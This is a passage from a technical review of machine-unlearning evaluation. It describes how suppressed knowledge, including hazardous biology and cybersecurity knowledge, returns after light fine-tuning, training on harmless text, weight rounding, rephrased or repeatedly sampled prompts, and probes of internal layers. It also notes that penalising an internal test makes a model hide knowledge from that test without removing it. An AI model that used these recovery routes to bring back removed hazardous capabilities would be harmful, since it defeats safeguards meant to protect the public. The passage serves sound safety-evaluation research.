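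Zeroing a component can also overstate how much a skill depended on it. Pochinkov and Schoots chose zero because most neurons' activations cluster there, but some attention neurons switch between two other values. Zeroing one of those gives later layers an input they have rarely received, and their response to it may cause part of the drop in score. Ablation can instead understate a component's role if a backup component takes over its work, because the score then hardly changes.

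Rauba and colleagues found many different combinations of cuts that suppressed the same subject. If cutting any one of several separate sets of matrices can disable chemistry, the knowledge can't be stored exclusively in one of them. Attempts to edit single facts provide similar evidence. Hase and colleagues (2023), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that the layers causal tracing identifies as important for a fact are not the best ones to change when editing it.

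A developer doesn't strictly need to know where the knowledge is stored, as long as the ablated model can't regain the skill. But none of the skill-removal results from selective pruning, SCALPEL or the least-privilege networks includes a retraining test. Sondej and colleagues did retrain their models after removing Python. They report that nearly every method they tried raised the loss on Python at first, but that relearning typically brought the skill back immediately.

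## What returns under further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also restores skills in models hundreds of times larger than the one Sondej and colleagues used. In general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a few dozen training steps usually restore most of the accuracy lost to unlearning, sometimes even when the training text is unrelated to the forbidden subject. The strength of this evidence depends on how the relearning test is designed.

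### Designing a relearning test

A relearning test can make a capability look gone when it isn't if the tester chooses the training data, number of steps or learning rate poorly. If the learning rate is too low, the weights hardly move, and if it is too high, the training damages the model. Longer training isn't always better either. When Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to bring back the titles of invented authors' books, their success rate dropped if they trained for more than 40 steps.

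Testers try many fine-tuning settings and report the highest score. Deeb and Roger searched widely over learning rates and training lengths to test RepNoise, a method meant to withstand fine-tuning, and the protected model ended up scoring as well as the fine-tuned original.

How much forgotten content returns depends on the fine-tuning data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares relearning on forget examples, on retain examples and on a mixture of the two, using the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. The mixture restored the most forgotten content for every unlearning method. Some models looked robust after training on retain examples alone, but regained most of the forgotten content once the data included forget examples.

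To test whether the targeted information is still in the weights, the tester must fine-tune on data that leaves out the answers to the test questions, or the model could simply learn them afresh. To measure how little fine-tuning restores a skill, the tester can include the forbidden material itself and count the steps or examples required. That count must be compared with an oracle model's, as in Jain and colleagues' test with plot twists. Deeb and Roger add that methods designed to slow fine-tuning distort the count.

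A developer may also want to know whether harmless fine-tuning accidentally restores a removed ability. Testing this requires the kind of data an ordinary customer would use.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger tested whether information remained in a model's weights after unlearning. They collected facts chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. After applying unlearning to all the facts, they retrained the model on 628 of them (set T) and tested it on another 157 (set V). If retraining on T restores accuracy on V, the weights must still have held the facts in V after unlearning, because T doesn't contain them.

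Three of Deeb and Roger's collections covered knowledge from the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated categories, and a filtered version of WMDP. The filter removed questions that overlapped or tested a skill, cutting 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The main results include only treated models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained material. For each of these, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through T, and kept the best result.

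They then computed a recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{A_V(\text{treated model after retraining})}{A_V(\text{original model after retraining})},$$

where $A_V$ is accuracy on V. They retrained the original model as well because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. For knowledge from the original training, $R$ was at least 88% with every method.

Even after Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25%, retraining restored high accuracy on the forgotten historical dates. Some of the gain may come from repairing damage to skills the model was meant to keep, but that repair can't supply a date that the weights no longer hold.

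The recovery rate does not correct for guessing, so its meaning depends on how well the original model performed. The table shows an invented example with four-option questions on two subjects.

| | Strong subject | Weak subject |
|---|---|---|
| Original model after retraining | 80% | 40% |
| Treated model after retraining | 70.4% | 35.2% |
| Recovery rate | 88% | 88% |
| Recovery rate above guessing | 83% | 68% |
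| Recovery rate if nothing were left | 31% | 63% |

The fourth row subtracts the 25% that guessing would earn from both accuracies before dividing:

$$R_g = \frac{A_V(\text{treated}) - 0.25}{A_V(\text{original}) - 0.25}.$$

The last row shows what a perfect removal method would score on the uncorrected measure. On the weak subject, a recovery rate of 63% could mean the model had lost everything. Sampling error also matters more for this subject, because Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of each accuracy at up to about 5.5 points either way, which is over a third of the subject's 15-point margin. A rate of 88% still means substantial recovery in both columns.

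### Facts learned in a later fine-tuning phase

Deeb and Roger's fourth collection, made up of random names and birth years, produced a very different result. They fine-tuned the model on this data, then tried to make it unlearn it. Retraining after RMU again recovered most of the birth years, but after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%.

This result is even stronger after allowing for guessing. As an oracle, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. In a related experiment, the fine-tuned model had 98% accuracy on the birthdays. If the original model here was about as accurate, a recovery rate of 35% would mean an accuracy of roughly 34%, only three points above the oracle, and the two methods would have come close to real removal.

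Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which fits the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. They tried only one collection of this kind, and RMU failed on it. Still, the contrast suggests that it matters where a task-specific model's unwanted knowledge came from. A headline sorter's knowledge of virology comes from the general model's original training, so the 88% figure is the relevant one. If the fine-tuning data had accidentally included confidential client names, unlearning might be more likely to remove them. The contrast also supports the suspicion that TOFU makes unlearning look easier than it usually is.

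An earlier version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays. Its list of people accidentally repeated a few names with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced the repeated names, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong answers. If a few repeated names can change the outcome this much, relearning tests with more overlap between training and test questions need careful checking.

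Retraining on T can also miss information. It works by undoing a general tendency to withhold facts, so it might fail if a model suppressed each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to the first half of a network's layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so that the facts had to remain in the weights. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, which forced the model to treat individual names differently. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The method worked in this case, but it might still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a network.

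Deeb and Roger's method, like their formal criterion, suits facts better than skills. They note that coding is hard to split into two independent halves, because practice on one half would improve the other. For a skill, testers have to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the skill back.

### Sixty-five treated models

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of how well unlearning holds up. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions per method at different points in training, and added one public model, for 65 models in total. They ran 11 tests on each model. In five, they searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge out, and in the other six they tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, pruning it or disturbing its internal state.

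To pick the best version of each method, they used an unlearning score, which rewards lost biology knowledge and penalises lost usefulness:

$$S = \frac{\left[W(M)-W(M')\right]-\left[U(M)-U(M')\right]}{W(M)-0.25}.$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the treated one, and $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. $U$ measures usefulness, with a weight of one quarter on MMLU, one quarter on AGIEval (another multiple-choice test) and one half on MT-Bench (a conversation test). The original model scores 0, and a model that drops to chance accuracy on the biology questions without losing any usefulness scores 1.

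For RMU, biology accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.26. Usefulness before and after was

$$U(M) = \tfrac14(0.64)+\tfrac14(0.41)+\tfrac12(0.78) = 0.6525,$$

$$U(M') = \tfrac14(0.59)+\tfrac14(0.42)+\tfrac12(0.68) = 0.5925.$$

The score is therefore

$$S = \frac{0.44-0.06}{0.70-0.25} = 0.84.$$

This formula doesn't account for the effects of fine-tuning the model. The table shows biology accuracy before the tests, after the most successful prompt, and after the most successful tampering.

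| Method | Before tests | Best prompt | Best tampering | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
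| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

RMU + LAT perturbs the model's activations during unlearning. RepNoise pushes the activations on harmful text towards random noise, and PB&J projects out directions that the forget set relies on. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning.

The unlearning score is a poor predictor of how long unlearning lasts. Representation rerouting scored highest, at 0.96, but tampering brought the model's biology accuracy back to 0.66, restoring 89% of the untreated model's margin over random guessing. ELM scored 0.95, and tampering restored the full margin. RMU resisted tampering better than either method, but the model still regained about 70% of the margin.

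Most of this recovery took little fine-tuning. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps on no more than 128 examples are enough to undo the leading methods, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples. In the smallest test, they updated the weights once, on 64 texts from harmless biology papers. Biology accuracy rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless papers can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so the answers must already have been in the weights.

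Fine-tuning can also be a useful test for a model whose users will never see the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two forms of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best prompt. The same was true of 60 models when the comparison used a separate set of prompts from the UK AI Security Institute. A fine-tuning test therefore gives a developer a cautious estimate of what prompts might bring out, including prompts nobody has thought of yet. However, the 65 models were all versions of one general model, and the relationship could differ in a small specialist model.

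### When a failed recovery means a broken model

TAR appears to be the exception in the table, since its biology accuracy did not rise above 0.36 in any test. But its MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that TAR models often struggled to write fluently. A model this badly damaged may fail to show knowledge it still has.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) finds the same problem more widely. Its relearning test covers 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B and averages accuracy over WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. The version treated with RMU regained 27 points, and one treated with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. Versions whose internal structure had changed a lot on general text regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A ranking based only on relearning might have rated these broken models the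 most secure.

Collapse doesn't prove removal either. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied 100 consecutive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, a general model, using gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code. They then fine-tuned it on the same material. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two unlearning learning rates.

| | Forget set | Retain set | School maths |
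|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| Lower rate, after unlearning | 9.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Lower rate, after relearning | 80.0 | 64.9 | 39.9 |
| Rate six times higher, after unlearning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rate six times higher, after relearning | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

At the lower rate, the model looked ruined, but relearning repaired everything. The maths column is the best evidence that its abilities had survived, because the model can't have learned to solve school maths problems from a small set of abstracts and code. The recovery on the forget set could partly be new learning, since the model was training on that material. At the higher rate, the same treatment left a model with almost the same scores before relearning, but relearning could not repair it.

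Xu and colleagues also tried other methods, and report one case in which targeted forgetting seemed irreversible and the model did not collapse generally. They found this combination exceptionally hard to achieve. With most methods and settings, relearning either brought the knowledge back or failed to restore a model that had already collapsed. Relearning results are therefore hard to interpret without measuring general ability before and after retraining.

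### Recovery by accident

The single update on harmless biology papers suggests that fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge without targeting it. Hu and colleagues tested this by using gradient-based methods to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuning it on background paragraphs. Another model wrote these paragraphs from public articles, and they contained no answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, the model averaged 5.92. With unlearning done through a LoRA correction, the averages were as follows:

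| Method | After unlearning | After background reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The grades probably exaggerate how much hazardous knowledge came back. In one published example, the treated model wrote broken fragments, so some of the gain must come from restored fluency, and the grader also rewarded answers for relevance to the question. Multiple-choice scores avoid that problem. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned treated versions of Zephyr-7B on only ten harmless examples from the retain set. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6% after RMU and from 29.5% to 52.7% after NPO. The untreated model scored 64.4%, and fine-tuning on a thousand examples restored all of the lost accuracy for both methods.

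For comparison, another copy of the model was trained to refuse questions on the same subjects. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 57.0%. By this measure, RMU held up no better than ordinary refusal training, although it was meant to be stronger.

The fine-tuning text doesn't even have to be about biology. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU using OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retain data. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in per cent.

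| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |

Some scores start far below 25% because the treated models often gave no answer. The last column shows results after 1,000 training steps. In a similar experiment, Doshi and Stickland tried to remove all knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set, and training on web pages again restored accuracy to roughly its original level. In most cases 100 steps were enough. The web pages probably included a little biology, but 100 steps can't have retaught the subject.

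Other studies found less recovery from training on harmless text. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (2026), also worked with Zephyr-7B but used Wikipedia passages as the harmless text. After 500 passages, accuracy on the biology questions rose back to 60.2% for NPO, against 64.6% for the untreated model. For RMU it was only 31.5%, barely above where it had started. RMU's accuracy recovered much more when the training text came from the forget set. Ten examples raised it from 29.1% to 48.4%, and 50 examples raised it to 63.9%.

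In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a small model that handles both images and text forget the faces of three celebrities. For one unlearning method, retraining on 1% of the forgotten photographs undid more than 80% of the effect. Retraining on up to 1,000 unrelated pictures restored nothing and mainly damaged the model's recognition of the faces it was supposed to keep. But recognising a face is a narrow visual skill and may behave differently from written knowledge of biology.

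### What makes harmless data restore a capability

Tian and Zhou attribute the difference from Łucki and colleagues' results to format. Łucki and colleagues retrained on multiple-choice questions written by a language model, while Tian and Zhou used running text like that used in the unlearning. Wikipedia may also have done so little to RMU because it was part of RMU's retain set. Unlearning had already held the model's internal state steady on such text, so further training on it had little to correct. Doshi and Stickland's web pages were more varied.

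*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives more evidence that form matters. It re-examines BLUR, a benchmark that sorts relearning data by how closely its topic matches the forgotten material. Much of the apparent advantage of data on similar topics in restoring that material came from similar sentence structure. In one test set, text with low topical relevance was about as similar in structure as the more relevant text, and restored about as much.

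In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of common English names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" appeared a varying number of times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", so that "Mark" appeared nowhere in the relearning data. When each original list had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did.

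They suggest that unlearning makes each word of a forbidden text less likely without breaking the links between the words, so restoring one part makes the strongly linked parts likely again. Among the other relearning texts they tried, English women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, while gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each did so in 9%. Almost any training therefore seems to cause a little recovery, and training on text that resembles the forgotten material seems to cause much more.

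*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that models treated with methods of RMU's type recover fully after fine-tuning on a small number of forbidden or related examples. It also finds that attempts to recover biology knowledge can bring back cybersecurity knowledge. Biology texts don't teach computer security, so a single mechanism probably suppressed both subjects, and disabling it for one exposed the other. If so, a developer who removes several hazards in one round of RMU can't assume that each is suppressed separately.

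All of these experiments used general models, but many task-specific models undergo this kind of harmless training. Suppose a company downloads a general model that has gone through RMU and fine-tunes it on thousands of customer questions and answers. The data is harmless, but it has the same form as a hazardous question with its answer, and there is far more of it than the ten examples that were enough for Łucki and colleagues. A model trained to sort headlines might be safer, because a headline followed by a class label looks less like the unlearned material, although nobody has tested this directly. The company can check whether hazardous knowledge has returned by rerunning the test for it after its own fine-tuning and after every later update.

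## What probes and prompts find without retraining

Developers can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining the model, by rewording questions, asking them repeatedly, rounding the weights or reading the model's internal activations. As in a relearning test, a recovered answer shows that the model still held the knowledge, unless the question or the test supplied it. Failure to recover an answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Most of the evidence comes from general models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and much of it concerns invented facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning.

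### Rewording and repeating the question

The simplest test is to ask for the unlearned fact in different words, another format or another language. Deeb and Roger cite Lynch and colleagues (2024), who changed only the question format and recovered information that an early unlearning method had hidden. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jang and colleagues (2025) restored a large share of suppressed facts by rewording or translating questions. If a tester can't recover a fact this way, other wordings they haven't tried might still recover it.

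Most tests also read a single answer, built by taking the most likely token at every step. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that this can hide a leak. A treated model may give the first token of a forgotten answer a low probability, but if random sampling happens to produce that token, the model becomes much more confident about the ones that follow. If each sampled answer leaks with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is

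$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A leak rate of 1% per answer gives a 63% chance of a leak within 100 answers.

Rybak and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model that had unlearned 10% of TOFU's invented authors. After SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, 2% of the questions leaked in the standard test, 18.5% leaked within ten sampled answers and 45.25% within 1,000. If all the questions had been equally likely to leak, 87% would have leaked within 100 answers, but only 34.5% did, so a minority of the questions leaked readily and most hardly leaked at all. After gradient difference, only 1.75% leaked within 1,000 answers. Any model will eventually guess some answers, so these rates should be compared with those of an oracle model sampled equally often.

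In their own adaptive test, Rybak and colleagues use a second model to rewrite each question based on the treated model's responses, and they count the search as a success if any version works. One model, trained to prefer "I don't know" answers, leaked nothing on 400 ordinary TOFU questions but leaked on 22% of them under the adaptive search. On 100 WMDP biology questions, another model's score rose from 32% to 66% with repeated sampling and to 93% with adaptive questions.

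The last figure may overstate what that model retained. The model that rewrites the questions is given the correct answer, so its rewrites could steer even a model that lacks the knowledge towards the right option. Testing a model that never learned the facts would have measured this effect, but the main experiments didn't include one. However, two other treated models reached only 31% and 33% under the same search, so it doesn't lead every model to the right answer.

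The methods also ranked differently under adaptive questions than under other tests. NPO and SimNPO had similar biology scores and relearned at similar rates, but the search succeeded on 60% of questions for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. On TOFU the order reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. Comparing methods may therefore need both tests, even though Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as the best prompt.

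### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. It is often the last step before a small specialist goes onto a phone or another device. The basic version rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

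where $N$ is the number of bits. The tester rounds the treated model and repeats the original questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did this with MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the novels' text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

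| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, no retain term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

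Models unlearned using methods with a retain term or KL penalty kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced rounding methods, gave similar results on the news articles. Rounding did not bring the knowledge back after gradient ascent without either addition, but that method had also reduced the score on the material to be kept to zero.

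Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by how little unlearning changes the weights. The learning rates are typically 0.00001 or less, against 0.0003 in the original training of Llama-3-8B, and retain terms limit the change further. If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a small change $\delta$ to each weight alters the rounded value of a share $|\delta|/\Delta$ of them. A change of 1 therefore alters 4% of the rounded weights at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. This is why rounding to 4 bits makes the treated and untreated models nearly identical. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring this share to check whether an unlearning update will survive rounding.

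A rise after rounding is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. Rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights, so it can't add information about the forgotten text. In terms of Deeb and Roger's criterion,

$$I(Q(U(\theta));Y)\le I(U(\theta);Y).$$

If the score for the removed knowledge doesn't rise after the model's weights are rounded, this shows only that the unlearning update was large enough to survive rounding. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) make the update large enough by concentrating it in a LoRA correction, but an update that survives rounding may still be easy to reverse by fine-tuning. Rounding can also affect subjects differently. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised the score for knowledge of the news articles by 9.4 points,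 to 28.8, and lowered the score for the novels by 5.4 points.

### What a linear probe can miss or invent

Activations may contain information that never reaches the output. To look for it, a tester gives the model labelled texts, records the internal state $h$ at some layer and trains a simple classifier, or *linear probe*, to predict the label:

$$p(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The result is the probe's accuracy on texts it wasn't trained on. If accuracy is high, the state contains information about the label that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy shows only that this probe couldn't extract the information from that layer on those texts, which is weak evidence about what the weights encode.

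Deeb and Roger point to RMU as an example, since probes on RMU models score low but jailbreaks can still bring out the knowledge. RMU disturbs the internal state on forbidden text, so later layers may not receive the signal needed to look up a fact. In the earlier example of a network that outputs $s\cdot m(x)$, no probe on the output could recover the fact once $s$ is zero, because a probe can only read what the network currently computes. Fine-tuning can restore $s$.

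A probe can also lead to the opposite error, suggesting that the model computes something when the probe has learned to compute it itself. In the earlier example where a concept depends on whether two coordinates match, a linear probe fails, but a probe with a hidden layer can get every label right. Its accuracy shows that the state contains the inputs to the calculation, but not that the model does the calculation. With enough parameters, a probe could learn much of a skill this way, and researchers could wrongly attribute that skill to the model.

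Simple probes and separate test facts reduce this risk, and running the same probe on an oracle model shows how much the probe can learn by itself. Another check is to refit with shuffled labels. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *K-Bench* for the directions that LEACE is meant to erase, and the real labels gave a significantly stronger signal than shuffled ones in 18 of 27 fits. But the signal was too weak to pass LEACE's threshold, so LEACE left the activations unchanged.

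Testers can also compare a probe with a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed such a classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of the advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

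In the same study, probes trained on a base model were about as accurate on a distilled reasoning model and a chat model made from it, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. The cosine of 35° is 0.82, so the old direction still captures much of the new one. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a base model's probe on a specialist model. But these probes detect harmful requests, and a model can recognise a harmful request without having the knowledge to fulfil it.

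### An audit by information decomposition

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, use probes to compare a model before and after unlearning. Let $Y$ record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let $B$ and $U$ be the final hidden states of the original and treated models on that text. The information about $Y$ in the original model has two parts:

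$$I(Y;B)=I_{\text{unique}}+I_{\text{shared}}.$$

The unique part is missing from the treated model, so the audit counts it as unlearned. The shared part is in both models and counts as residual knowledge. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues train one probe on each model, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and require their predictions to agree:

$$I_{\text{shared}}=H(Y)-\min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\left[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B)+H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\right].$$

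$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the model, and the other two terms are the probes' prediction losses. If half the texts belong to the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The probes then typically give the right label a probability of about 0.66 when residual knowledge is 0.41 bits, and about 0.53 when it is 0.08 bits.

The audit covered Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the TOFU benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama. *Forget quality* is TOFU's own score for how closely a model's outputs resemble those of a retrained model.

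| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The near-zero result for the retrained model suggests that the probes weren't simply picking up the wording of the questions. Goel and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge, either by fine-tuning or by removing from the activations a direction linked to refusal. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family, and with the success of removing the direction at 0.45 to 0.56. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data, based on how confidently the model predicts the text, correlated less strongly, at 0.39 to 0.51 for fine-tuning and 0.24 to 0.44 for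 removing the direction.

The audit tests whether a text can be recognised as part of the forget set, not whether the model can answer questions about it. Unlearning trains a model to treat forget texts differently, and that alone could make them recognisable even if the facts were gone. Comparison with the retrained model can't rule this out, because that model never went through unlearning. A high score is still a warning, but because the estimate is a lower bound, a low score doesn't guarantee that unlearning worked. RMU has the lowest score here, yet Łucki and colleagues undid most of its effect on another model with ten harmless examples.

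Goel and colleagues also use the two probes to decide when a deployed model should decline to answer. If the probes give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that a question belongs to the forget set, its risk score is

$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|).$$

For one question, probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 gave 0.82. For another, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.17 gave only 0.12, because the treated model no longer showed the trace. Blocking high-risk questions raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, but blocking only suppresses whatever knowledge is left.

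### Reading the middle layers as words

Researchers can also translate an internal state into words without training a probe on the facts. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final state by an output matrix $W_U$ to score every token in its vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies that matrix to a state from an earlier layer. This assumes that middle and final layers represent things the same way, which may not be true after unlearning.

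Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, use a correction called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in the state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects a later state $h_{\text{late}}$, averaged over ordinary text:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{late}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right],\qquad z=W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The vector $z$ contains the token scores. Song and colleagues' test, J-Access, uses questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them. It counts how often part of the author's name appears among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the middle-to-late layers, using only questions where the name is absent from the model's answer. If $A$ is that rate, the score is

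$$\frac{A(\text{treated})-A(\text{oracle})}{A(\text{original})-A(\text{oracle})}.$$

A score of 1 means the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in a model that was never trained on the author.

Song and colleagues tested 398 public models that had unlearned 10% of the fictional authors in TOFU by eight methods. In 85% of the models, the forgotten names were more accessible than in the oracle model, and the median score was 0.69. Invented names that no model had seen gave no such signal, and refitting the lens after unlearning changed little. The scores agreed fairly well (correlation −0.72) with the depth score from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which is higher when removal is deeper. That test copies internal states from one model into another and measures how well the receiving model predicts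 the forgotten names.

J-Access ranks RMU and NPO in the opposite order from Goel and colleagues' audit. The median score was 0.88 for RMU models, close to no removal at all, and 0.00 for NPO models. The disagreement may have several causes, because the studies used different models, settings and labels. They also looked at different layers. Goel and colleagues examined the final hidden state, while Song and colleagues looked earlier in the network. A name that is readable in the middle of the network but gone by the end would produce this pattern, and a developer who checked only the last layer would miss it.

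To see whether J-Access predicts recovery, Song and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the oracle the same training and subtracted its gains. J-Access correlated with the amount of recovery at 0.35 and with the number of steps to recover at −0.70. A version that searched for words from the answers as well as names correlated with recovery at 0.71 within each method. However, among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, which are the ones a developer would most want to check, the correlation with recovery was only 0.18.

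J-Access scored 0.504 at predicting which facts would return, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, and that retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. That would fit the broad recovery in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

### When developers train against the test

Song and colleagues added a penalty on readable names to the unlearning loss to lower the model's J-Access score. This made unlearning less durable, even though a high score can be a sign that forgotten answers will return. The last column of the table shows the share of forgotten answers that returned after fine-tuning.

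| Model | J-Access | Depth score | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Gradient difference, deep removal | 0.09 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Gradient difference, shallow removal | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |

The penalty made the names harder to read with the lens, but the depth score barely changed and more of the answers came back. The model had apparently learned to represent the names in a way the test didn't detect. The last two rows show that a low J-Access score can accompany lasting removal when nobody has trained the model directly to lower that score. Developers who use an internal measure to guide unlearning therefore need a different test to judge the result.

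### Agents with more than one output

A model working as an agent writes down its reasoning, calls tools and reads the results, so a forgotten fact can appear somewhere other than the final answer. To test this, Yu and colleagues built K-Bench, for which they invented 5,000 people, each with a birth date, address, occupation and employer. They put these details in one place at a time: the weights, the prompt, a searchable text collection or a database. A question counts as leaked if the secret appears in any of six outputs, which are the reasoning, tool requests, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer and a summary requested afterwards.

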